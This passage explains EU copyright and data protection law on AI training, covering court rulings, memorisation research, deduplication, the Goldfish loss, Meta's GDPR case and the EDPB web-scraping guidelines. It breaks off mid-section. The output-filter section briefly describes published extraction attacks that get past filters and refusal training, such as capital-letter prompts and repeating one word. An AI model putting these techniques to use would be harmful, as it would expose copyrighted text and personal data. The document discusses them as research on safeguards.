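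The opinion treats the trained model separately from the copies that developers make before and during training. The Munich court accepted those copies but ruled against the ones memorised in the model, so Szpunar's general rule that training is permitted does not by itself protect a model that reproduces a whole song.

The judges may not decide this issue in *Like Company*. If they follow Szpunar and decline to answer the questions on training, their ruling will not address the Munich court's view of memorisation, and another court would have to refer the matter. The Munich appeal court could do so, as could Germany's Federal Court of Justice in *Kneschke v LAION*, although that case concerns the building of a dataset rather than a trained model.

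### When a chatbot's answer infringes

Szpunar wants the Court to concentrate on the chatbot's answers. Press publishers have no monopoly on news, so a chatbot may report the facts in an article. According to the press release on the opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he sees a possible infringement if the article was accessed unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall, or if an answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

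Under the opinion, the provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. This gives providers an incentive to build safeguards, because good ones could protect them from liability. Safeguards on the output help providers less under the Munich judgment, which treats the copy in the parameters as an infringement even before anyone enters a prompt.

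### Training outside the EU

The territorial limits of copyright have already weakened rightsholders' claims. In the London case, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

The Munich court's view of memorisation gives rightsholders a basis for claims in Germany even when a model was trained elsewhere. If a model contains copies of song lyrics, a company makes another copy whenever it loads the model onto a server in Germany. The order against OpenAI therefore covers storage on infrastructure in Germany. A provider could move its servers abroad, but it could still be liable for the lyrics it shows to German users.

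The Suno judgment goes further by forbidding the company from reproducing the songs in the United States to train an AI model that generates music, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Under EU rules on applicable law, courts normally judge copying by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. An order about copying in the United States would therefore ordinarily depend on US copyright law, and does not imply that German copyright applies worldwide.

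Szpunar accepts in his opinion that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality. He discusses separately, under the hypothetical questions, whether EU copyright can protect works against training outside the Union. The Court does not need to settle that question to rule on the answers.

Recital 106 of the AI Act extends the copyright-policy duty to training abroad, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying takes place. The stated reason is fair competition, because a provider could otherwise gain an advantage in the EU by training under looser copyright rules elsewhere.

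Recitals explain a law but are not binding on their own, and this one concerns the duty in Article 53(1)(c), not copyright itself. Suppose a US company ignores a French newspaper's opt-out while training a model in Texas. The AI Office could ask why the company's policy did not prevent this and eventually fine it. The newspaper could not use the recital to claim damages. It would have to show an infringement under copyright law, such as the company's chatbot reproducing a protected article in answers to users in France.

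### What Measure 1.4 asks of engineers

Measure 1.4 of the Code of Practice commits signatories to safeguards against infringing outputs, whether they run the model in their own products or supply it to other companies. They therefore cannot leave the prevention of such outputs entirely to the businesses that build on their models.

The Code does not prescribe a method or set a maximum rate of copying. Its third draft committed signatories to reasonable efforts to stop models from memorising protected content to the extent that they repeatedly produce infringing outputs. The final text mentions only the outputs. A provider could therefore satisfy the measure with a filter that blocks song lyrics in outputs and, in the Munich court's view, still infringe copyright because the lyrics remain in the model's parameters.

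To find out what a model has memorised, researchers usually give it the beginning of a training document and compare its continuation with the original. They may count only exact matches or use a score such as ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the same order even if some words differ. They have to turn off web search, because retrieved text would look like memorised text.

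*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found, using exact matches, that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times a text appeared in the data and the length of the prompt.

Models memorise some works far more than others, which average rates don't show. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that even the largest models they tested had memorised little of most books. But for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token passages with a probability of at least one half. Famous works, such as the hit songs in the GEMA case, are the most likely to cause copyright problems because so many websites quote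 them.

### Deduplication as a legal safeguard

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured how much deduplication reduces memorisation. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of a web dataset, let the models write freely and counted the tokens that belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data:

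| Training data | Share of generated tokens copied from the data |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1.9% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% |

The effect is large because memorisation rises faster than the number of repetitions. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

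Deduplication that removes whole documents can miss repeated song lyrics. Suppose two websites print the same 250-word lyric, each with 250 words of its own about the singer. The pages have about a third of their five-word sequences in common. With that overlap, the MinHash settings of the Turkish pipeline described earlier would have about a 0.2% chance of flagging the pair, so both copies would almost certainly stay in the data. If hundreds of such pages exist, the model is trained on the lyric hundreds of times.

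Removing repeated passages would catch the lyric, because the rest of the page doesn't affect the match. This method takes more computation and can damage documents by cutting legitimate quotations and standard phrases. Neither method removes the last copy of a work, and a large model can memorise some texts that appear only a few times in its training data.

### The Goldfish loss

Apertus, the Swiss model that honours later opt-outs, also uses a training method meant to prevent verbatim memorisation. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*.

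A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The loss is a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. For a text of *n* tokens, the ordinary loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token *xᵢ*. The sum runs over all the tokens. The Goldfish loss leaves some of them out:

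*L*(Goldfish) = −(1/*m*) Σ *gᵢ* log *P*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *gᵢ* is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for every other token, and *m* is the number of tokens that remain in the calculation.

In the sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at nine every morning", the method might omit "nine". The model would still receive "nine" as input when it predicts "every", but it would never be trained to predict "nine" after "leaves at". When the model later generates the sentence, it has to predict the time based on other ferry timetables in its training data. If it predicts "eight", the copy is no longer exact, and the text that follows may diverge further.

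If the omitted tokens were chosen at random each time, a song that occurred on 100 pages could lose different words in each copy, and the model could learn the complete lyric from the copies together. The method therefore computes a fingerprint from the tokens just before each position and uses it to decide whether to omit the token there. Identical passages then lose the same tokens wherever they appear.

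Hans and colleagues tested the method under conditions that strongly encourage memorisation, training Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss, which omits about one token in four from the loss calculation.

Apertus omits far fewer tokens, about one in 50, and bases each decision on the preceding 50 tokens. This removes little of the training signal, since only about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens don't count towards the loss. To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues put passages from public-domain books into the training data, some of them 128 times. The finished models reproduced these passages hardly better than passages they had never seen.

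This is good evidence for exact repetition, the easiest case for the method because identical copies always lose the same tokens. Websites rarely print lyrics identically. One may write out the chorus each time while another writes "Refrain". A single different token changes the fingerprints for the next 50 positions. If two copies lose tokens independently, the chance that both lose a given token is 0.04%. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that near-copies with different omissions can defeat their method. Developers could reduce the problem by standardising spaces and punctuation before computing the fingerprints, but that would not help with a missing chorus.

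Short passages can also escape omission entirely. At a rate of one in 50, about 36% of 50-token passages have no omitted token. In a passage of 500 tokens, the method omits about ten, but the model may still guess them. If it guesses each one correctly half the time, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in 1,000 attempts. If it guesses each correctly nine times in ten, as it might with the predictable words of many pop songs, it will succeed about 35% of the time. A court would probably not excuse a copy because a few words were wrong, since some of the lyrics in the Munich case were only nearly identical to the originals.

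### Output filters

A provider can't apply the Goldfish loss to a finished model without retraining it, so it has to work on the outputs. A filter can compare the model's text with an index of protected works and stop the answer when it finds a long match. The index can store fingerprints of short word sequences instead of readable copies of the works.

Such filters are easy to evade if they look only for exact matches. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match and still obtained memorised text with small changes of style (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2023). For example, if a user wrote the prompt in capital letters, the model would continue the passage in capitals. Looser matching would catch this but also block more lawful quotations.

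Providers can also train a model to refuse requests for lyrics, but this does not reliably delete what it has memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the chatbot began to produce other text, and the researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data for about $200. OpenAI had trained the model as a helpful assistant, and ordinary conversations revealed little of what it had memorised.

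The choice of safeguard depends partly on how a provider releases its model. A company that offers the model only through its own service can filter every answer and extend the filter after a complaint. Users who download a model's parameters can run it without any filter, so developers of open models such as Apertus have more reason to prevent memorisation during training.

None of the training methods helps with text that a chatbot retrieves from the web. A model trained with the Goldfish loss can still copy an article it has just fetched, because the article is in its context. To meet Szpunar's test, a provider would have to compare each answer with the retrieved pages and require the model to report the facts in different words. It would also have to decide how much similarity to allow, because the opinion sets no word limit.

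## Meta's training on Facebook and Instagram posts: the legal basis under the GDPR

A provider that may copy a text under copyright law still needs a legal basis under the GDPR if the text contains personal data. Since 27 May 2025, Meta has trained its AI models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in the EU without asking for their consent. It relies on legitimate interest, and a German court has accepted this in urgent proceedings.

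### The first plan, the pause and the restart

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its language model on adults' public posts. In June Meta told users that training would begin on 26 June. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, announced complaints in 11 member states. It objected that Meta's new privacy policy also covered non-public data, as the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch recounts in *AI hot mess* (2025). Meta replied that it would use only public content.

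The DPC also had concerns, and Meta paused the plan that same month. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, for a common position. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out general criteria for AI models and does not assess any particular company.

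Meta then revised its plan and announced on 14 April 2025 that training would start on 27 May. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, lists the changes Meta had made at the regulator's request, including a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, de-identification of the data and filters on the model's output. The DPC did not formally approve the training, but it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. Regulators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg had meanwhile told users to object if they did not want Meta to use their posts, according to Euronews (2025).

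The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction on 12 May, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May. German courts make only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings, and Meta just had to show that its version of the facts was more likely true than not. The judgment is final, but the association can still bring ordinary proceedings, as heise online's *Urgent decision* explains.

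### Interest and necessity

The Board's Opinion applies the GDPR's three tests for legitimate interest to AI models: the interest itself, necessity, and the balance against people's rights.

Under the first test, the interest must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. One of the Board's examples is developing a conversational assistant. Meta described an assistant that would answer questions, help plan holidays, draft texts and adapt to regional customs. The Cologne court accepted this interest and held that a commercial interest is enough.

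Necessity was harder to show. The association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only users' conversations with its AI assistant, and wanted Meta to justify every item of data. The court replied that the law cannot require the impossible, since the Board accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for training. It found no sufficiently reliable alternative. Crawling the open web would intrude more on people's privacy, because Meta's safeguards would not work there, and would be less useful for learning regional customs.

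The court did not require Meta to measure how much the posts improved its model. Meta could in principle do this by training small models with and without a sample of posts, as the Apertus researchers did with opted-out websites. Pesch argues that courts and regulators should demand this kind of information, which companies could obtain by training and testing models purely for research. A court would then know how much the public posts of millions of people improved the model, and could compare that with the improvement from synthetic data.

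### The balance between Meta and its users

In the third test, the result depends heavily on how the company designs the processing. The Board tells authorities to consider the type of data, the possible consequences, and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Five of Meta's choices counted in its favour in Cologne, although each had limits:

| Design choice | Effect on the court's assessment | Limit |
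|---|---|---|
| Public posts only | Anyone could already read the posts, and search engines could find them | Many users published them long before they had heard of AI training |
| Adults' accounts only | Meta excludes what children post themselves | Adults post pictures of children and information about them |
| Notice by email and in the apps | Users had about six weeks to decide | It does not reach people without an account |
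| Objection form, or a switch to private posts | Users could keep their posts out before training began | Schools, businesses and other institutions cannot object |
| Removal of direct identifiers | The model is less likely to reveal facts about a particular person | The remaining text is still personal data |

The court considered the consequences for most people fairly minor, because the posts were already public and a detail that appears only once in a huge dataset will probably not reappear in the model's output. This fits research showing that memorisation rises steeply with repetition in the training data. The risk is therefore probably higher for someone whose name and story appear in hundreds of posts.

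The court held that users had to expect Meta to train on anything they published from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. It found no such expectation for earlier posts, even though Meta's email to Facebook users covered everything they had shared publicly since opening their accounts. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, preferred 27 May 2025 as the cutoff.

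Training on the older posts still passed the test because users could object or make the posts private. The court also gave Meta's interest extra weight, citing a recital of the AI Act on the EU's ambition to lead in trustworthy AI. This argument is weak because the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected and the recital does not mention the use of social media posts.

The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), had pointed to an earlier case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising, notably because users could not reasonably expect Meta to use their data this way without their consent. This argument does not apply to the newer posts if, as the Cologne court held, users had to expect the training. For the older posts, the Cologne court relied on the objection form to make up for the lack of this expectation.

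It is debatable how far Meta's objection form counts as extra mitigation. The Board distinguishes measures that reduce the impact on people from those that the GDPR requires anyway, and only the former should count. Article 21 of the GDPR already gives people a right to object for reasons relating to their particular situation, so the form adds something only insofar as it makes objecting easier or Meta accepts objections that Article 21 would let it refuse. The form asks for a reason, as Cole reports in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (2026), and two users said online that Meta had approved their objections. If Meta approves every objection, whatever the reason, the form offers more than the GDPR requires.

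The association also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services without consent. The court held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset does not combine them in this sense, because Meta does not link posts by the same person. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court could not ask the European Commission or the Court of Justice whether this interpretation was right.

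### Other people's posts and sensitive data

Suppose a man writes in a public Facebook post that he visited his friend Anna, who has no Facebook account, on a cancer ward. Anna has received no notice, she cannot make the post private, and the objection form protects her only if the man uses it. The Cologne court acknowledged that people in Anna's position cannot prevent the training, but it found that their interests did not outweigh Meta's, because Meta had removed direct identifiers and the remaining intrusion was rather small.

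The post also reveals something about Anna's health, and health data is one of the GDPR's special categories. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not an exception. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest, the prohibition covers the whole dataset even if only one item is sensitive. The Cologne judges had no doubt that Meta's dataset contained sensitive items.

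One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. The court applied it to users who write about their own health or politics in a public post. It does not cover Anna's diagnosis, because only she could decide to publish it.

For people like her, the court adapted a rule for search engines. Under a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice, a search engine must comply with the prohibition on sensitive data only after the person concerned asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court held that a similar rule applies to training if the company does not deliberately look for sensitive data. Meta would have to act only once Anna asked it to remove the information from the post or the training data. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody could train a large model in the EU, which the legislature cannot have intended when it passed the AI Act.

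The comparison with search engines is imperfect. A search engine can stop showing a link within days, and the person can check that it has gone. The court accepted that deleting data from a trained model is possible only to a limited extent. Meta told the court it would leave such data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade. Anna would also have to discover the post first. The judges recognised that their solution was uncertain and said a court in ordinary proceedings should consider referring the question to the Court of Justice.

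### Criticism and later cases

Law firms largely welcomed the judgment. Freshfields (2025) found it convincing, and Taylor Wessing (2025) said it offers important guidance for any company that wants to train AI on its customers' data.

Pesch considers the court's reasoning fundamentally flawed and also criticises the procedure. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, told her that the court relied on informal statements by a Meta manager, although the judgment describes them as formal affirmations, which are criminally punishable if false. She also criticises the weight the judges gave to the DPC's statement, which appeared the night before the hearing and discusses no provision of the GDPR.

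According to the same two people, the Hamburg commissioner expressed serious concerns at the hearing and announced urgent action against Meta in Germany. He dropped the plan after the judgment, citing the need for a consistent European approach. The court had relied on the fact that the DPC had not prohibited the training, and the Hamburg authority then deferred to the court.

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied for a second injunction on 27 June 2025, a month after training began. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because it came too late to be urgent. SOMI had known of the plan since April and could have applied before the training started. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful, but it found that adults' posts inevitably bring children's data into the training set, as PPC Land reports.

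In May 2025 noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and said it might seek an EU-wide injunction, followed by a class action for damages that could reach billions. In a list of collective actions updated in or after June 2026, noyb still described the injunction against Meta as planned. An injunction case would test Meta's legal basis better than the urgent applications, because a court could hear full evidence and refer questions to the Court of Justice.

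Meta's use of data has also grown since the Cologne judgment, which concerned only public posts on its own platforms. In October 2026, Meta published new terms for business accounts that allowed it to use content from websites connected to those accounts, including for training. After protests, it postponed the change from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train" and limited the use to advertising and business products. Cole notes that the new wording still gives Meta considerable freedom to develop products with this content. Customers named on a shop's website have even less reason than Facebook users to expect Meta to use their data in this way.

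The DPC is still working on the subject. In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, with chapters on legal bases, the right to object and data minimisation. On 4 December it announced that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training (Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026)).

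### When a model counts as anonymous

If a finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and nobody can demand that the provider erase their data from it. In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority took the view that large language models contain no personal data. According to Pesch's sources, its commissioner abandoned this position at the Cologne hearing.

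The Board rejects any general answer in its Opinion. It considers that a model's parameters can "absorb" information about people even though they contain no readable records. The Munich court later reasoned in much the same way about song lyrics. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data:

1. Someone extracts that person's data from the model directly.
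2. Someone obtains the data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

A low average risk of revealing personal data is therefore not enough to make a model anonymous. A model that reveals one person's telephone number is not anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about millions of others. Some models, such as those trained to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

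Authorities must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and how much money and time those means take. Cheap attacks therefore matter more than expensive ones. The Board cites the attack on ChatGPT described earlier, which many people could afford to repeat.

A provider that claims its model is anonymous has to document this. The Board suggests that authorities look at how the provider chose its sources, removed personal data and trained the model. One recognised training method is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. Authorities should also look at tests against known attacks, but passing a test shows only that the model resists that attack.

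Output filters do not protect a model that anyone can download. Meta has released its Llama models for download, so it would have more difficulty proving that they are anonymous than a company whose model only its own employees can use.

The Opinion refers authorities to the most recent European guidance on the general meaning of anonymity. In December 2024 that was a 2014 opinion by the Board's predecessor, under which data may be anonymous if nobody can single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. The Board's 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation will become the main reference once the Board adopts a final version. Until then, a provider takes a risk if it treats its model as anonymous only because the training data contained no names.

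### What follows from unlawful training

If a provider had no legal basis for training, the Board says that authorities can choose the measures they consider proportionate. Under the GDPR, these range from a warning to a fine or an order to erase data. Whether anyone may keep using the model depends on whether it contains personal data and who uses it.

If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the authority must decide case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful. The answer depends partly on whether training and use serve separate purposes.

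A company that uses another developer's model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. For example, a bank that builds a customer service tool on the model should ask where the training data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The check can be brief if the tool poses little risk to people. For a model trained on Facebook posts, the bank could point to the Cologne judgment, although refusing an injunction is not the same as finding that the training was lawful.

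In the third case, a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. The Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier violation does not affect that operation. The developer could still face a fine for the training. It might decide that the model is worth more than the fine, but it would first have to meet the strict test for anonymity.

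### The proposed amendment

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. People's interests could still override the company's, and people would have an unconditional right to object. The package would also create an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. A company that found such data would have to remove it, or keep it out of the model's output if removal took disproportionate effort. This would give some protection to people whose sensitive data appears in posts, without requiring them to find the posts first.

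The member states approved their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. They had already dropped the Commission's much-criticised new definition of personal data. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the draft from earlier that month, which would let companies train on personal data without consent if they met certain standards. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology in an otherwise technology-neutral law. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pressed for further changes to the GDPR, and Germany proposed exempting certain companies and non-profits from it altogether.

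noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text, now Article 88bis, a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. In noyb's reading, it presumes that the interests of AI companies override those of the people concerned, including people who were never their customers and posts that are decades old. noyb also argues that the safeguards the Council added are empty, because they refer to duties and a right to object that already exist in the GDPR. On the right to object, the criticism seems justified. The existing right depends on a person's particular situation, so a mere reference to it offers less than the unconditional right in the Commission's proposal.

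The effect of changing the law would depend mainly on what remained of the third test. Under current law, Meta has to show that its safeguards are good enough, which is why it changed its notices and objection form in 2025. Little would change if the law merely confirmed that AI training can be a legitimate interest, since the Board and the Cologne court already accept this. But a presumption that the company's interest prevails would require users to prove otherwise and give companies less reason to offer safeguards before training.

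Supporters of the reform argue that the current rules hold Europe back. Aura Salla, a conservative who is one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. She would prefer European data to stay with European companies, and wants the EU to use trade talks to make US companies at least pay for it. noyb expects the reform to help mainly the large US companies, because they have the most data and capital. Both could be right, since the same permission may help Meta much more than it helps a small European developer.

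Supporters of the amendment can point to a July 2026 study by Governance AI, which found that 11% of advanced language model releases reached Europe later than the United States or not at all, and attributed this to data protection rules (reported in Euronews, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026). About nine in ten releases had no such problem. The amendment would help only where uncertainty about the legal basis caused the delay, and a company may hold back a product for other reasons, such as how it handles users' conversations. Meta's training started 11 months later than first planned, but the company added most of its safeguards during that time.

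Salla's fellow negotiator, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. In October 2026 the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members. Parliament plans to adopt its position in February 2027, which it must do before it can begin negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission.

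## The 2026 guidelines on web scraping: removing personal data from training text

Meta could notify its users and give them a form for objecting, but a developer that scrapes the open web usually has no contact with the people whose data it collects. Their protection therefore depends mostly on what the developer leaves out or deletes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describe what Europe's data protection authorities expect such developers to do.

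### A draft after the consultation

The EDPB adopted the guidelines on 7 July 2026 and accepted comments until 30 October. They were still a draft in mid-November, when the consultation page offered only the first version. The final version could take most of a year. An earlier consultation, on guidelines for online platforms, closed in October 2025, and the EDPB (2026) did not report on the responses until the following September. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, a commentary for privacy professionals, expects small changes and considers a major redesign unlikely.

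The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web, hire someone else to do it or reuse data that others have scraped. A developer that trains on Common Crawl is therefore responsible for its own use of the personal data in it. The Code's commitments on crawling, by contrast, do not cover datasets scraped by others.

The draft does not cover data brokers that scrape the web only to supply datasets to others. The American privacy organisation EPIC objects that these brokers will therefore skip the steps that should come before scraping, such as limiting what they collect. EPIC also believes that developers can almost never lawfully use scraping for AI training, and wants the Board to state more firmly when they cannot. The Board, however, accepts that legitimate interest can justify scraping and that data minimisation does not rule out training on large volumes of data.

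### The steps of data minimisation

The Board lists six steps for the time before collection and three for during or after it. The examples in the last column are partly the Board's and partly illustrations:

| When | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Consider synthetic data | Generate customer emails instead of collecting real ones |
| Before | Define precise collection criteria | Crawl only pages in one language or on one subject |
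| Before | Map and inventory the data | Record which sources contain which kinds of personal data |
| Before | Filter out unnecessary categories | Skip folders of bank transactions or location data |
| Before | Exclude certain types of website | Skip social networks used mainly by minors |
| Before | Exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping | Skip sites that use robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHAs against scrapers |
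| During or after | Filter by format | Remove telephone and social security numbers |
| During or after | Replace real data with synthetic data, where feasible | Swap real customer records for invented ones |
| During or after | Anonymise or pseudonymise, where feasible | Replace names with placeholders |

In October 2026 the Board condensed the draft into a four-page summary for AI developers. According to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), the summary omits the legal reasoning but keeps the checklists, including the advice on sites that block scrapers.

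For data on health, religion and other special categories, the draft is stricter than the Cologne court, which held that Meta had to act only on request. The EDPB would let developers rely on the Court of Justice's ruling on search engines only if they collect such data unintentionally, cannot reliably tell in advance where it is, and take precautions. These include filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data as soon as they identify it, testing the model against attacks and filtering its output.

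### From copyright signal to privacy signal

Under copyright law, rightsholders can use a robots.txt file to object to text and data mining. The Board says that, as part of data minimisation under the GDPR, developers should exclude sites that use the file to oppose scraping. It also considers the file relevant when developers weigh their legitimate interest against people's rights, because someone who knows that a site blocks scrapers is less likely to expect a developer to collect what they post there.

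The Board compares two content-sharing platforms. The first does not ban scraping and tells its users that others may scrape their content, so they can reasonably expect AI developers to do so. The second blocks scrapers with robots.txt and a CAPTCHA (a test designed to let people in and keep software out) and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so those users cannot reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their content.

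If a website has no robots.txt file or other opt-out, developers can use the copyright exception, but they still need a legal basis under the GDPR for any personal data. The Board points out that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

An opt-out that fails under copyright law may still count under the GDPR. The picture agency's ban in *Kneschke v LAION* was not machine-readable, but people could read it, so it could still affect what they expect to happen to their data. A private research organisation such as LAION can disregard opt-outs under the copyright exception for research, but it would still have to consider a site's objection when relying on legitimate interest under the GDPR.

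In another of the Board's examples, a developer uses only public sources where people have manifestly published the content themselves, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation and names its sources. The Board would generally accept legitimate interest in that case. However, a general web crawl could hardly meet the first condition, because much of what it collects about people was published by others.

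Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* criticises the use of robots.txt as a privacy signal. Zyte is a web scraping company, so it has an interest in the outcome. Zyte argues that robots.txt reflects the platform's wishes, which may contradict those of a user who posted something so that everyone could see it. It also argues that a block cannot count as a prohibition if the absence of one does not count as consent.

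The first argument is a fair objection to the minimisation step, under which developers should exclude a site whether or not its users know about the block. Platform defaults make this problem worse, since even the site's owner may not have chosen the setting. The second argument is weak, because consent requires a clear act by the person, while the balancing test takes many circumstances into account.

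The new function adds little work during crawling for providers that already follow robots.txt. The rules for old archives are less clear. The Board requires a legal basis for reusing scraped data as well as for scraping it, but does not address blocks that a site added after the crawl. A retroactive filter like the one used for Apertus would be the cautious choice.

### Four ways to remove personal data

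The simplest method is to exclude whole sites, because one decision covers every page and software does not have to read the text. But excluding a patient forum also removes its general medical advice, and personal data from other sites, such as an obituary in a local newspaper, stays in the training text.

Pattern matching is more selective. A developer writes a regular expression, a formula that describes a string's form. For an email address, it might describe a run of letters, digits or dots followed by an @ sign and a domain name. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, has a two-letter country code, two check digits and up to 30 more characters. Software can use the check digits to test whether a match is plausible, and only about one random string in 97 will pass. Pattern matching is fast, but names have no fixed format to match, and some are also ordinary words.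 "Berg", for example, can be a surname or the German word for a mountain.

To recognise names, developers train a model on labelled text. de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe a detector that anyone can download. It works as follows:

1. The model splits the text into tokens and looks at up to 128 tokens on either side of each one.
2. It estimates how well each of 33 labels fits the token. There are eight categories, such as private names, private addresses and passwords. Each has four labels for the token's position (beginning, middle, end or a single-token match), and one further label means "none of these".
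3. A decoding step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that a name cannot end before it has begun.
4. Other software deletes the marked passages or replaces them with placeholders.

Running Privacy Filter on training text takes little compute because the model uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion parameters for each token. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, processing the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.025% of the compute used to train the larger Apertus model.

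Some personal information contains no name or number, for example "the baker's youngest son is back in rehab". A developer can use a large language model to check from the context whether a passage reveals something about a real person, but this takes far more compute than searching for names and numbers. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would take about a third of the compute needed to train a model of that size on it.

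Even careful redaction rarely makes text anonymous. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) reports that the Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation still use three criteria: whether someone can single out a person, link records about them, or infer information about them. In a small town, a redacted sentence that mentions the baker's son still allows all three.

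### What Apertus replaces and what it leaves

Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, report that they used pattern matching to find email addresses, IP addresses (numbers that identify a device or connection on the internet) and IBANs. They replaced each one with a marker showing the kind of identifier it replaced.

Suppose a web page reads: "Jana Novak, born 3 May 1980, lives at 14 Mill Lane and has diabetes. Call 555 0142 or write to jana@example.org." The filter would replace only the email address, leaving the name, date of birth, home address, telephone number and diagnosis. It also has no pattern for passport numbers, payment card numbers or social media handles.

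The developers left mathematics and code out of this step because the patterns produced too many false matches there. A software version number such as 10.4.2.1 looks like an IP address. Because this step skipped code, real addresses in programmers' comments could remain unless the makers of the source datasets had removed them. In the public summary of version 1.5, Swiss AI states only that it filters for personal identification information "when applicable".

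The Apertus step falls short of the draft, which appeared ten months after the model, because it does not remove telephone numbers, and these are on the Board's list of things to filter by format. The developers could add more patterns with little effort, although telephone numbers vary by country and are easy to confuse with other numbers. The Goldfish loss offers little protection because a telephone number is short enough for a model to memorize despite it.

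### How many identifiers a detector misses

Two measures describe a detector's errors. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds, and precision is the share of its matches that are real identifiers. If a corpus contains *N* identifiers, and the detector has recall *R* and precision *P*, then

identifiers left = *N* × (1 − *R*)

harmless strings removed = *N* × *R* × (1 − *P*) / *P*

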